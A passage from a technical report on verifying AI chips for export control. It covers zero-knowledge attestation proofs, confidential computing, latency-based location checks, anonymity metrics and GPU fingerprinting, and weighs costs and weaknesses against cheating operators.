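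The work does not grow with the length of the list, as it does with EPID's signature list. Revoking a diverted chip also becomes simple. Its serial number is in the device certificate, so someone only has to report that number missing, without needing an old signature from the chip.

The tag prevents the operator from counting one chip twice. A hash of the serial number and the month would give each chip one tag per month, but NVIDIA could tell which chip produced which tag, because it knows every serial number it has issued and could hash them all within seconds.

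Frigo and shelat's pseudonyms suggest a safer method. When the operator installs a GPU, it picks a long random secret $u$ and sends a hash of it to a registrar, along with an ordinary attestation that identifies the chip. The registrar signs the serial number together with the hash, and refuses to register the same serial number again. From then on, the tag is

$$T = F(u, \text{month}),$$

where $F$ is a function whose output looks random to anyone without $u$. The proof shows that the registrar signed this $u$ for the serial number in the GPU's certificate, so the operator cannot invent a new secret to get a second tag.

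The overseer discards any proof whose tag it has already seen that month, just as it would discard a repeated DAA pseudonym. The registrar knows which chips have enrolled but cannot compute their tags. Enrolling is much like joining a DAA group, except that the secret sits on the server and the GPU needs no new firmware. A thief who copied the operator's secrets could therefore link old tags to chips.

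### An estimate of the cost

A similar proof is already in use, though to lower blockchain fees rather than to protect privacy. AWS signs attestations for its Nitro Enclaves, a kind of isolated virtual machine, with ECDSA on the P-384 curve. Checking these attestations directly on a blockchain had become too expensive, so Espresso Systems, which builds blockchain software, integrated zero-knowledge proofs that the attestations are valid.

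NVIDIA's GPUs also sign on P-384, but no published benchmark covers their reports, so the figures here are estimates based on the Longfellow benchmarks. Those use P-256, whose numbers are two-thirds as long. On P-384, each multiplication takes about 2.25 times the work and each signature needs 1.5 times as many steps, so a signature takes about 3.4 times the work overall. Three signatures should therefore take around 130 milliseconds instead of 38.

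This assumes that Longfellow's trick of doing the proof's arithmetic modulo the curve's own prime, $p$, also works for P-384. The trick requires $p^2 - 1$ to be divisible by a large power of 2. For P-256 that power is $2^{97}$, and for P-384 it is $2^{33}$, which is still ample.

Hashing takes longer to prove than the signatures. The 64 measurements alone fill about 3 kilobytes, and the report and two certificates together might total 6 kilobytes. In Google's benchmarks, proving a SHA-256 hash of about 2.1 kilobytes of data took 244 milliseconds on an older laptop. NVIDIA uses SHA-384, which takes about a quarter more work per byte, so proving the hashing of 6 kilobytes would take roughly 0.9 seconds.

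That gives about one second per GPU. Reading the certificates, searching the lists and checking the registrar's and revocation signatures would add to this, so three seconds is a more cautious estimate. One processor core could then generate the proofs for a site of 1,000 GPUs in 50 minutes. Longfellow verifies in about half the time it takes to prove, so the overseer would need 25 minutes. At one megabyte per proof, the site would send a gigabyte a month.

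However, certificates can be awkward to process. *Confidential Computing Proofs*, by Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues, cites a system for ordinary web certificate chains that needed 3 million equations, and estimates that this takes one to two minutes per proof. Even at two minutes per GPU, the proofs would take only 33 hours of one processor's time each month.

A change of signature scheme would matter more. If NVIDIA switched to ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant standard, proving would take much longer. Frigo and colleagues need 858 milliseconds to prove a single ML-DSA signature, about 50 times as long as for P-256.

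Standards could make the method easier to adopt. The European Union's age-verification specifications list Frigo and shelat's scheme as a planned experimental feature, and *Longfellow ZK* (Frigo and shelat, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes it in detail. A second draft, *Schnorr-Type Proofs of Possession for ECDSA Device Binding* (Levin and Zacharakis, 2026), describes a scheme that hides only the signer's key and supports only the P-256 curve, so it would not suit a GPU.

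### What the parties still have to trust

| Change | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Removed | The overseer keeps each chip's identity and configuration secret (it no longer receives them) |
| Removed | NVIDIA does not misuse certificate-status queries (operators download a signed list instead) |
| Moved | Software that reads the report checks it correctly; now the proof program and its setup have to be sound |
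| Moved | The overseer recognises repeated serial numbers; now the registrar has to enrol each chip only once |
| Unchanged | NVIDIA's root key certifies only genuine chips |
| Unchanged | The chips' keys stay secret |
| Unchanged | The measurements describe the firmware that is running |
| Unchanged | The approved list contains only firmware that enforces the rule |

The proof program needs the most scrutiny, because its mistakes don't show up in use. If it didn't compare the report with the overseer's challenge, an operator could reuse a report from last year and the proof would still verify. Someone reading the raw evidence might notice the old date.

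Such mistakes do occur. Trail of Bits' *Google Longfellow* (2025), a security review, lists 13 issues, two of them of high severity. In one of these, the software loaded a circuit without checking its identifier, which shows which set of checks the circuit contains. According to Frigo and colleagues, none of three completed reviews raised an issue with the zero-knowledge scheme itself. Both sides would have to study the GPU program as closely as these reviewers studied Longfellow, and agree on every later change to it.

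As with DAA pseudonyms, a stolen chip key could add at most one chip to the count, because every false report signed with it would need the same serial number.

As with property-based attestation, the overseer can no longer search old evidence for a faulty build. If each proof included a commitment to the underlying report, however, an operator that kept its reports could later show that they didn't come from the faulty build.

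### Proofs about customers' work

A GPU's report contains nothing about the programs it runs, so an overseer needs other evidence to tell whether a customer trained a forbidden model. In principle, zero-knowledge proofs can also provide evidence about programs. The operator commits to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and proves that the committed model produced a given output, without revealing the weights or the customer's text.

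A zero-knowledge proof adds far more overhead than a signature, and published figures are hard to compare. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a paper in which a small neural network ran in about 0.008 seconds and took 0.6 seconds to prove, about 75 times as long. It also cites a projection that proving one block of a language model as wide as the smallest GPT-2 would take 68 seconds. That GPT-2 has 12 blocks, so proving a single pass would take nearly 14 minutes.

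Newer systems handle much larger models. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a project called Attestable reported 53 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 on one H100. The proofs were 4 to 8 megabytes, and an ordinary processor verified them in under 0.7 seconds. Attestable did not publish the total proving time, so the overhead remains unclear.

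Proving a whole training run is not yet practical. Models train on trillions of tokens, and each token takes about three times as much arithmetic in training as in ordinary use. Even if an H100 could prove 53 tokens per second and training took no extra arithmetic, proving a run on 15 trillion tokens would occupy 1,000 H100s for nine years.

However, an overseer needs proofs for only a random sample of requests. zkLLM, an older system, takes about 800 seconds on one GPU to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, so one GPU could prove about 3,200 randomly chosen requests a month. If an approved model had handled all of them, the overseer could be 95% confident that unapproved models had handled less than 0.1% of that month's requests. At a site with 1,000 GPUs, generating these proofs would occupy a thousandth of the GPUs.

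Sampling works only if the overseer can choose from a complete record of what the chips did. Otherwise, the operator could leave the forbidden work out of the record and prove the rest honestly.

### A secure processor that releases only the result

Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft compare zero-knowledge proofs with confidential computing. With confidential computing, the operator and the overseer agree on a program that checks the private records inside a protected environment. If the records pass, the hardware signs a statement containing the program's hash and the result. The overseer never sees the records but learns that the agreed program approved them.

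The processor runs the check at nearly its normal speed. Russinovich and colleagues put the overhead of recent protected environments below 10%, and that of zero-knowledge proofs at several orders of magnitude. The signed statement is also small, about 640 bytes for AMD's SEV-SNP, and a laptop verified one in 13 milliseconds.

Cloud customers may care more about who has to see the data. Whoever makes a zero-knowledge proof needs all of the private inputs, so an operator could not prove anything about a customer's work without the access that confidential computing is supposed to prevent. A protected environment can instead take records from the customer and the operator separately and show neither party the other's.

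Having secure hardware run the check and sign the result, instead of using a zero-knowledge proof, requires everyone to trust the processor's maker and the secrecy of its keys, which researchers have extracted several times. If a processor error flips a bit during the check, the hardware may also sign a false result, whereas the same fault in a zero-knowledge prover produces a proof that fails verification.

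The two methods can also be combined. The processor's statement is itself an attestation that identifies the processor, and Russinovich and colleagues note that a zero-knowledge proof could hide that identity.

### Agreements between rival states

Governments that distrust each other may not accept either method alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways of checking compliance, so that one failure does not ruin the whole system. One, the secure-processor approach, relies on security features built into AI chips. Two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

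*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes the worst case, in which each side is a government working with all of its companies. Cankaya doubts that a chipmaker could convince a rival state that it would resist its own government, so the design does not require both sides to trust the same digital chip.

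Network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving the AI servers and send the verifier only signed hashes of it. The operator keeps the original data. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to feed the matching data into an isolated evaluation environment inside its own facility. Computers from different sources each run the same check there and compare results, and only an answer in an agreed format leaves the facility. If the operator had altered the data, it would no longer match the hashes.

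The evaluation environment is plan A, and zero-knowledge proofs are plan B. Cankaya wants a system that governments could install within weeks or months, using existing parts, for less than 10% of the cost of the AI hardware and ideally less than 1%. Proofs about large models do not yet meet those conditions. The rules may also change, or require judgement about what a model was used for, and it is easier to load a new inspection program onto an ordinary computer than to turn each new rule into a circuit.

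Cankaya expects proofs to replace the evaluation environment if they become fast enough, because the verifier's computers would then never have to handle the operator's secrets. The taps would still be needed, since a proof can cover only recorded work.

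## Proving that a chip is in a permitted country

A GPU's attestation report contains no location, so a GPU smuggled across a border still produces valid reports. Fleet Intelligence attaches a place name, but the operator types it in. An overseer who doesn't want to rely on the operator needs evidence that depends on where the chip is.

Satellite positioning is poor evidence of a chip's location. The signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre, and they can be forged. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, cites an attack that did this for about $200. The paper proposes timing the chip's replies to messages instead.

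### Timing a signed reply

A landmark is a server at a known location, run by someone the overseer trusts. It sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock. The chip signs the nonce and sends it back, and the landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. If the round trip took time $\tau$, the signal covered the distance $d$ between them twice in that time. It cannot have travelled faster than light, whose speed $c$ is about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so

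$$d \le \frac{c\,\tau}{2}.$$

If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel from the landmark to the chip and back, the chip is within 1,500 km of the landmark, because signals can't travel faster than light, about 300 km per millisecond. Signals in optical fibre travel at only about 200 km per millisecond, so if the signal travels through fibre, the chip is within 1,000 km.

Only the 1,500 km bound is secure. The 1,000 km estimate assumes the signal went through ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel through air at nearly the speed of light, so an operator with a direct radio link could answer in under 10 milliseconds from 1,400 km away.

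Other estimates are tighter but easier to cheat. A later plan, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven network researchers. Its landmarks time messages to one another to measure how delay relates to distance in their region. For each delay, the plan sets a maximum distance that holds in about 95% of observed cases. The landmarks ping each chip around 20 times and use the fastest reply, to reduce the effect of congestion.

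These estimates assume that internet traffic takes its usual detours. Brass and Aarne give the example of a message from Moscow to New York, which travels 11,050 km although the cities are 7,500 km apart. An operator that leases its own "dark" (unused) fibre can avoid such detours and make a chip look closer than it is. Brass and Aarne estimate that a fibre from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdańsk in Poland, about 100 km away, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month.

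The secure bound rules out this kind of cheating, but many honest chips would fail it. After testing it on real ping times, Brass and Aarne expect that chips near a landmark would often reply too slowly to prove they are nearby, perhaps in more than half of cases.

An operator can always delay a chip's replies. Brass and Aarne cite attacks on location estimates that moved a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. With the secure bound, extra delay only enlarges the circle where the chip could be, so the overseer can treat a slow reply as no proof of location.

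The time the chip takes to sign also increases the radius, by 3,000 km if signing takes 20 milliseconds. The landmark could subtract the usual signing time, but an operator who found a way to speed up signing could then make the chip appear closer than it is.

A better solution is to sign after the timed exchange. The chip picks a secret random number $m$ and sends the landmark a commitment to it. The landmark sends its own random number $r$, and the chip immediately returns $r \oplus m$, which takes almost no computation. The chip then reveals $m$ and signs a record of the exchange. An accomplice next to the landmark could not have given the quick answer, because nobody outside the chip knew $m$ at that point.

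Even this shows only where the chip's key is. Someone who extracted the key could leave it in a small device near the landmark and take the GPU elsewhere. Tee and Happel therefore propose recognising GPUs by their physical characteristics instead, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*.

### Singapore and southern Malaysia

Suppose a chip's export terms allow it to be in Malaysia but not in Singapore. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Singapore, so if a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from the chip in 0.6 milliseconds, the chip is within 90 km of the landmark and cannot be in Singapore.

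Now suppose the chip is in the Malaysian state of Johor, 40 km north of the strait that separates it from Singapore. One landmark is 40 km west of the chip and another is 40 km east, and both are 10 km further from the strait than the chip is. Each landmark is about 41 km from the chip and measures a round trip of 0.42 milliseconds, close to the minimum for perfectly straight fibre. The secure radius is 63 km, so the circle around each landmark extends 13 km past the strait. A chip in Singapore could have given either reply but not both, because the overlap of the two circles ends about 1 km north of the strait.

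If each reply took another 0.1 milliseconds, the overlap would extend 17 km past the strait and would no longer prove that the chip is in a permitted country. Assuming that signals travel at fibre speed would reduce the original radius to 42 km, and either landmark alone would then be enough, but a radio link is faster than fibre and could make that radius too small.

| Chip's location | Landmarks | Round trip | Secure radius | Does this rule out Singapore? |
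|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | One, in the same city | 0.6 ms | 90 km | Yes |
| Johor, 40 km from the strait | Two, each 41 km away | 0.42 ms | 63 km | Yes, but only with both circles |
| The same site | The same two | 0.52 ms | 78 km | No |
| Johor Bahru, 2 km from the strait | One, in the same building | 0.1 ms | 15 km | No |

In the last case, the chip would have to answer within about 13 microseconds, which leaves almost no time for network equipment. Proving that a chip is in Singapore and not Malaysia is difficult everywhere on the island, because almost all of it is within 25 km of Malaysia. For sites near borders, the later plan suggests more landmarks or digitally signed satellite signals, such as those from Europe's Galileo system. The data centre would have to install an antenna to receive these signals.

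### Prototypes and costs

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested how well timing can locate rented GPUs. They measured delays from a machine that was supposed to be in Sofia to 30 landmarks. The tightest limit put the machine within 3,168 km of one landmark, which ruled out nine distant cities, including New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik.

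They got much better results by timing messages to the machine from a large public network of measurement devices. With 168 of these, they placed a B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre. They discarded a 169th because its reply time was physically impossible for its registered location. They could place a V100, an older GPU, only to within 270 km of its claimed site because the nearest usable device was further away.

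These results are encouraging for honest operators but don't show how the method would perform against cheating. Alpay and Alpay calculated their circles at fibre speed. The device nearest the B200 measured a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which gives a radius of 79 km at fibre speed, but the secure radius, calculated at the speed of light in a vacuum, is 118 km. The B200's replies also came from an open network port on the server, not from a key inside the GPU.

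A separate demonstration did use the H100's built-in ability to prove its identity. The landmarks in that demonstration were ordinary servers rented in Google's cloud, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, call this version "rudimentary". NVIDIA has since added delay measurements to Fleet Intelligence, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. NVIDIA says the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

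Cost estimates depend mainly on the number of landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware at under $1 million and the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which matches Transformer's figure of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year. Brass and Aarne say in their summary that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. At $25,000 per server per year, that would pay for at most ten landmarks over four years, so they must be describing a much smaller network.

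### CSET's assessment

The most detailed assessment of location methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in September 2026. It judges the methods by four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only timed pings and physical inspections currently meet all four. Video inspections, inspections by mail, inventory software, satellite positioning and methods based on nearby networks fall short on security, and some also fall short on verifiability or accuracy.

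Avellar and Grunewald rate asking owners to mail in randomly chosen chips at short notice as highly effective, the same rating they give timed pings.

CSET also compared costs by simulating more than 10 million scenarios. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. The result depends on what CSET assumed about smugglers, since nobody knows how many chips they divert or how hard they would try to defeat the pings. CSET describes the cost of a ping system as "feasible but non-trivial" and still recommends inspections to follow up suspicious results.

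Physical inspections and ping-based location checks have different weaknesses. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment in which smugglers allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers with copied serial-number stickers. A replica could not sign a landmark's challenge. But an inspector can look around a building, while a ping shows only the approximate location of one key.

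CSET thinks the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention. Pings are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a CSET figure reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so they can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. They also don't show who is using a chip. CSET expects them to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but not to stop it.

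CSET recommends that a third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security run the landmarks and the servers that report results, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chipmaker that ran them would be investigating its own customers. Whoever runs the landmarks needs good security. Brass and Aarne cite work in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted a machine's apparent location by about 700 km.

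### The dispute over feasibility

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale. He writes that smugglers could easily disable pings or route them through other networks, while the burden would fall on honest companies. He also points out that the location of a GPU in Singapore would not show whether it serves an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

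Hoefer is right that operators can disable pings and that location doesn't identify the user. Rerouting is less of a problem than he suggests, because a detour adds delay and so cannot make a distant chip look closer to a landmark.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored a bill to require location checks, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". MIT Technology Review reported the quotation, according to a summary by Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm it.

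NVIDIA's own software now measures delays, so it is hard to argue that the basic technique is infeasible. No one has yet tested whether the technique would withstand a determined government.

Hoefer's remaining objection is that a tracking system could reveal sensitive locations to attackers. Supporters reply that timing gives only a rough area. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that companies like NVIDIA already collect far more invasive data about their customers. That comparison is fair for NVIDIA, but a foreign overseer doesn't receive this data today. Even a rough area may identify a site, since a circle with a 44 km radius might contain only one large AI data centre. The landmark also receives the network address that the reply came from.

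### A third party that reports only yes or no

The independent operator that CSET recommends could also keep the site's location private. It would collect the timings, use them to check whether the chip was in a permitted country, and tell the overseer only the result.

The third party would still learn the chip's site, and the overseer would have to accept its verdict without seeing the evidence. To allow later checks, the third party could keep the signed timings and give the overseer a hash of them. A host state may see little difference between an operator certified by the US government and the US government itself. Landmarks could run their measurement software in protected environments that release only the result, but the company running the servers could still see where the traffic came from.

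### Coarse regions

The landmarks could instead report a large region, such as a country or a group of provinces. But if they measure the chip's location precisely and then discard the detail, the operator still has to trust them to discard it.

The operator could also make the measurement less precise. It would time its connection to each landmark, then delay every reply so that the round trip took exactly 10 milliseconds. The measurement would then show only that the chip was within 1,500 km of each landmark. Random delays would work less well, since a landmark could send repeated requests and use the fastest reply.

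Delaying replies is practical only if the whole circle of possible locations still fits inside permitted territory. In the Johor example, an extra tenth of a millisecond was enough to make the proof fail, so sites near borders have to reveal their locations most precisely. The overseer would also have to allow the delays, since AI Frontiers reports that an unusually large area of possible locations could be a sign of tampering.

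### An anonymous credential in the reply

A chip could respond to the landmark with a DAA signature instead of one from a key that identifies it. The response would show that a genuine chip was within a certain distance of the landmark, without revealing which chip.

The signature would have to come after the timed exchange. DAA signing took between 0.07 and 0.22 seconds on the TPMs described earlier, and including even 0.07 seconds in the timing would add 10,500 km to the radius, more than half the greatest possible distance between two points on Earth.

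This method hides the chip's identity but not its site. The landmarks' operators can still see the timing and the network address, and they may know who owns the data centre. The method would mainly prevent them from tracking an individual chip from one site to another.

Anonymity also makes it easier to borrow chips. If an operator has sold a GPU abroad, another GPU in the permitted country could answer in its place. As in a chip count, a basename shared by all sites would expose the substitution if the substitute GPU also answered for itself.

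### A proof about hidden coordinates

A zero-knowledge proof could show that a site is inside a border without revealing the site's location. The operator commits to the site's coordinates. To show that a hidden coordinate $x$ lies between two limits $a$ and $b$, the operator proves that neither $x-a$ nor $b-x$ is negative. It writes each difference in binary, commits to every digit, and proves that each digit is 0 or 1 and that the digits together represent the difference.

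Suppose the permitted strip runs from 5 to 12 and the site is at 7. Subtracting 5 from 7 and 7 from 12 gives 2 and 5, or 0010 and 0101 in binary. If the site were at 3, the first difference would be −2, and no four binary digits add up to a negative number. To handle a real border, the two sides could divide the country into triangles, and the operator would prove that its site is in one of them without revealing which.

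The proof shows only that the committed coordinates are inside the border, not that the chip is at those coordinates. If the coordinates come from a satellite receiver, someone can spend $200 to fake the signal and still get a valid proof. If the operator types them in, the proof is no more reliable than the operator's own claim about where the chip is.

A signed location label has a similar problem. *Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud* (2015), a report by the US standards agency NIST, describes a prototype in which an administrator gave each server a label and stored a hash of it in the server's TPM. The server reported the label along with its firmware measurements, and the cloud's management software ran a customer's work only on servers that passed both checks. This made it hard for malicious software to change the label unnoticed. But if someone moved the server to another country, the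 label would stay the same until an administrator changed it.

Timing measurements are a better basis for the proof. Each landmark would sign its measurement, which places the chip within a circle around that landmark, and give it to the operator. The operator would then prove that the circles overlap only inside the permitted country, without showing the overseer the timings or which landmarks took part. The landmarks would still know where the site is, so this method protects the site's location only if they are independent of the overseer.

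The chip could also time the landmark by sending it a random number and measuring how long the signed reply took to arrive. If the landmark replied to anyone who asked, the request would reveal a network address but not that it came from an AI chip. However, the overseer would have to trust the chip's clock, because an operator that slowed it to half speed would halve the apparent distance.

| Method | Who still learns the site? | What does the overseer have to trust? |
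|---|---|---|
| Third party reporting yes or no | The third party | The third party's measurements and verdict |
| Coarse regions | Whoever measures, unless the operator holds back its replies | The landmarks |
| Anonymous credential | The landmarks, though not which chip answered | The landmarks and the credential's issuer |
| Proof over a location label | Whoever assigned the label | The person who assigned it, and that nobody has moved the server |
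| Proof over landmark timings | The landmarks | The landmarks' clocks and signatures |
| Proof over the chip's own timings | Possibly nobody, though landmarks see a network address | The chip's clock |

### Chips that stay silent

None of these methods can force a smuggled chip to report its location. Its new owner can disconnect it from the internet, and Avellar and Grunewald note that a chip cannot respond while it is in transit or in a warehouse. The overseer learns of a problem only when an expected reply doesn't arrive.

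The overseer can see which chip is missing if each reply identifies the chip that sent it. If replies are anonymous, the overseer can only compare the number of replies with delivery records, as in a monthly count, and would need the operator's help to find out which chips are missing.

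## How small groups and side information identify an anonymous chip

An anonymous signature hides a chip only among the chips that match everything else the overseer knows, such as the chip's country and when its statement arrives.

### From a million chips to one company

In a hypothetical example, NVIDIA has issued anonymous credentials to 1,000,000 chips. A statement that reveals only the issuer could come from any of them. If it also reveals the chip's model, it could come from 200,000 chips. Adding the firmware version reduces this to 20,000, and adding the country reduces it to 400.

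A chip hidden among $N$ equally likely candidates has $\log_2 N$ bits of anonymity. Each bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates.

| What the statement discloses | Chips that fit | Bits left |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer only | 1,000,000 | 19.9 |
| Model | 200,000 | 17.6 |
| Model and firmware version | 20,000 | 14.3 |
| Model, firmware version and country | 400 | 8.6 |

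If NVIDIA had also divided its chips at random into 100 small revocation groups, each statement would lose another 6.6 bits of anonymity, leaving about four chips that could have made it.

If one company owns all 400 chips in a group, an attestation statement from any of them identifies that company, even though the chip itself still has 8.6 bits of anonymity.

*ℓ-Diversity*, by Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, describes the same problem in medical records. In its example, a hospital publishes a table in which every patient shares a postcode area and age range with at least three others. A neighbour who knows Bob's age and address can narrow his record down to four. All four patients have cancer, so the neighbour learns Bob's diagnosis without knowing which record is his.

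The right measure of an AI chip's anonymity is the number of different owners in its group. An operator rarely minds if others can tell which of its identical GPUs signed a statement, but it may not want a rival or foreign government to learn which chips it owns and which firmware flaws it has not fixed. FIDO's batches of 100,000 security keys protect users' privacy because the keys in each batch belong to many different people.

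Owners are seldom equally likely, and Serjantov and Danezis, in *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity*, propose a measure that allows for this. If owner $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of having sent the statement, the anonymity in bits is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Suppose three companies own 360, 30 and 10 of the 400 chips. If each chip is equally likely to be the anonymous one, the probabilities that it belongs to each company are 0.9, 0.075 and 0.025, which gives an entropy of 0.55 bits. Three equal owners would give 1.58 bits. By this measure, the anonymity is about the same as with one and a half equal owners.

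This measure can also mislead. *Technical Privacy Metrics* (2015) reports the criticism that a large number of unlikely candidates raises its value. If one company owned 200 of the chips and 200 other companies owned one each, the formula would give 4.8 bits, about the same as if 28 companies owned equal shares. Yet anyone who guessed the large company would be right half the time. An operator should look at both the largest owner's share and the number of bits.

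### What the signature leaves exposed

A statement reaches the overseer over a network, and the sender's address often shows whose network it came from. Alpay and Alpay could see that their rented machine in Sofia was on the network of Vivacom, a Bulgarian telecoms company. An operator with its own block of addresses would be even easier to identify.

Chips in one cluster also tend to report together. If 72 statements arrive from one address within a second, they probably come from one GB200 rack, so anyone who identifies the owner of one chip has identified the owner of all 72. Purchase records can reveal who the owner is. If 576 new chips start reporting in March and one company in the country took delivery of eight such racks in February, the statements are probably from that company.

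Maintenance leaves gaps in the attestation reports. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence gives operators graphs of past errors and downtime, so anyone with access to this telemetry could match a server's downtime to the missing reports.

Attacks on other anonymous systems have used side information to identify participants. Ethereum is a blockchain with more than a million validators, participants that vote on new blocks by signing messages. A validator's key does not reveal which computer the validator runs on. In *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators* (2024), Heimbach, Vonlanthen and colleagues linked many of these keys to internet addresses without breaking any cryptography.

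Researchers located more than 15% of all Ethereum validators in three days by exploiting how the network limits traffic. By default, each computer forwards votes from only two of the network's 64 sections. If it sends a vote from another section, one of its own validators probably cast that vote, and a few repetitions make this nearly certain. The researchers used four listening computers, which cost about $100 each per day, and found one machine that hosted over 19,000 validators.

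Heimbach and colleagues had no list of correct answers to check their results against, but on about 94% of the machines, the validators showed signs of belonging together, such as funding from the same account. The attack also used plenty of data, because a validator votes every 6.4 minutes. A chip that reports once a month gives an observer far less data.

### How repeated reports narrow the field

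Suppose eight companies, A to H, each own 50 of the 400 chips. One chip reports three times in January under the same basename, so its statements share a pseudonym. The overseer also knows when each company's site was down for maintenance, so it can rule out any company whose site was down when the chip reported.

| Statement arrives | Sites down that day | Owners still possible | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|
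| Before any statement | None | A to H | 3.0 |
| 6 January | A, B, C | D, E, F, G, H | 2.3 |
| 14 January | D, E | F, G, H | 1.6 |
| 23 January | F, H | G | 0 |

This is an intersection attack. No single statement gives the owner away, but only company G was online for all three.

Missing statements can be just as informative. Suppose F and G are the only candidates left, and the chip sends no statement on a day when F's site is up and G's is down. If chips at working sites miss 1% of their statements, this silence had a 1% chance if the chip is F and was certain if it is G, so it multiplies the odds of G over F by 100. *Hang With Your Buddies to Resist Intersection Attacks* (Wolinsky, Syta and Ford, 2013) applies the same reasoning to people who post online under pseudonyms. Those people are often silent by choice, so a single silence reveals less about them than about a chip that is required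 to report.

Wolinsky and colleagues also used a month of public chat room records to measure how quickly real crowds shrink. In a football room with 1,207 users, someone who used a pseudonym for up to an hour could hide among at least 250 people who were online throughout. Only 10 to 30 people in each room they examined stayed online for the whole month. When they simulated an attacker who also learned from silences, an unprotected user lost most of their crowd within the first hour.

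Changing the basename every month forces the attacker to start again, unless something else links the chip's attestations across months, such as a fixed network address or a model that only one site in the country uses.

### Recognising a GPU by its physical differences

Manufacturing leaves small differences between GPUs of the same model. In a paper for a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Tee and Happel tested whether these differences can replace a stored key.

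A GPU contains many small processors that work in parallel. Tee and Happel's program makes them race to increase a shared counter and records the value each one reads. Over many rounds, the order in which they reach the counter forms a fingerprint of the chip. The verifier sends a seed, a number that sets random delays in the race. A new seed gives a new fingerprint, so an operator cannot replay an old one.

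One experiment used 24 rented H200s and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. Eight of every ten runs served as references, and each of the other two was matched to its closest reference. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Using the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval lower bound of 98.5%.

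Picking one GPU out of 24 takes 4.6 bits of information, whereas picking one out of the 200,000 in the constructed example takes 17.6. Tee and Happel expect larger fleets to need more runs per chip. They have not yet tested whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes in temperature, or whether an attacker could simulate a chip. The program's running time of about 2.9 seconds also weakens location checks, because an operator who made the program 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to move the GPU about 4,350 km further away without delaying the reply.

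Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, found a different fingerprint: the time each of a GPU's 142 processors takes to read from a shared cache. Two L40s had almost the same average, 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the pattern across processors differed enough to tell them apart every time. An hour at full load did not change the pattern. However, two chips are too few to reliably estimate how often a larger fleet would contain two similar patterns.

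Fingerprints would help an overseer who distrusts stored keys, because a decoy with a stolen key would also have to reproduce the GPU's physical behaviour.

Chip fingerprints threaten an operator that wants anonymity, and unlike a leaked key, a fingerprint can't be replaced. Alpay and Başaran needed no special access to fingerprint GPUs, so any customer who can run programs on a rented GPU could recognise it when renting it again, or compare fingerprints with other customers. If the customer could also ask the chip for its pseudonym under the overseer's current basename, they could link that pseudonym to the fingerprint. The firmware should therefore refuse such requests from customers.

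An overseer that receives only signatures can't fingerprint a GPU, because fingerprinting requires running a program on it. But if the overseer also requires fingerprints and has the reference measurements, it can identify the chip despite the anonymous signatures.

### Remedies and what they cost

Relays can hide the sender's address. In a mix network, each relay collects messages from many senders, delays them and sends them on in a different order. One honest relay on the route breaks the link between sender and message, but mixing adds delay and, in some designs, dummy traffic. Mavroudis and Elahi (2025), in *LLMix*, trained a model on simulated traffic to guess which of two people was writing to a given recipient. Its guesses improved as it observed more messages, and some mixing methods protected people better than others with the same average delay. A monthly count can arrive hours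 late, but a timed location check would not work with that much delay, so the overseer would have to give up such checks or run them over a direct connection that reveals the address again.

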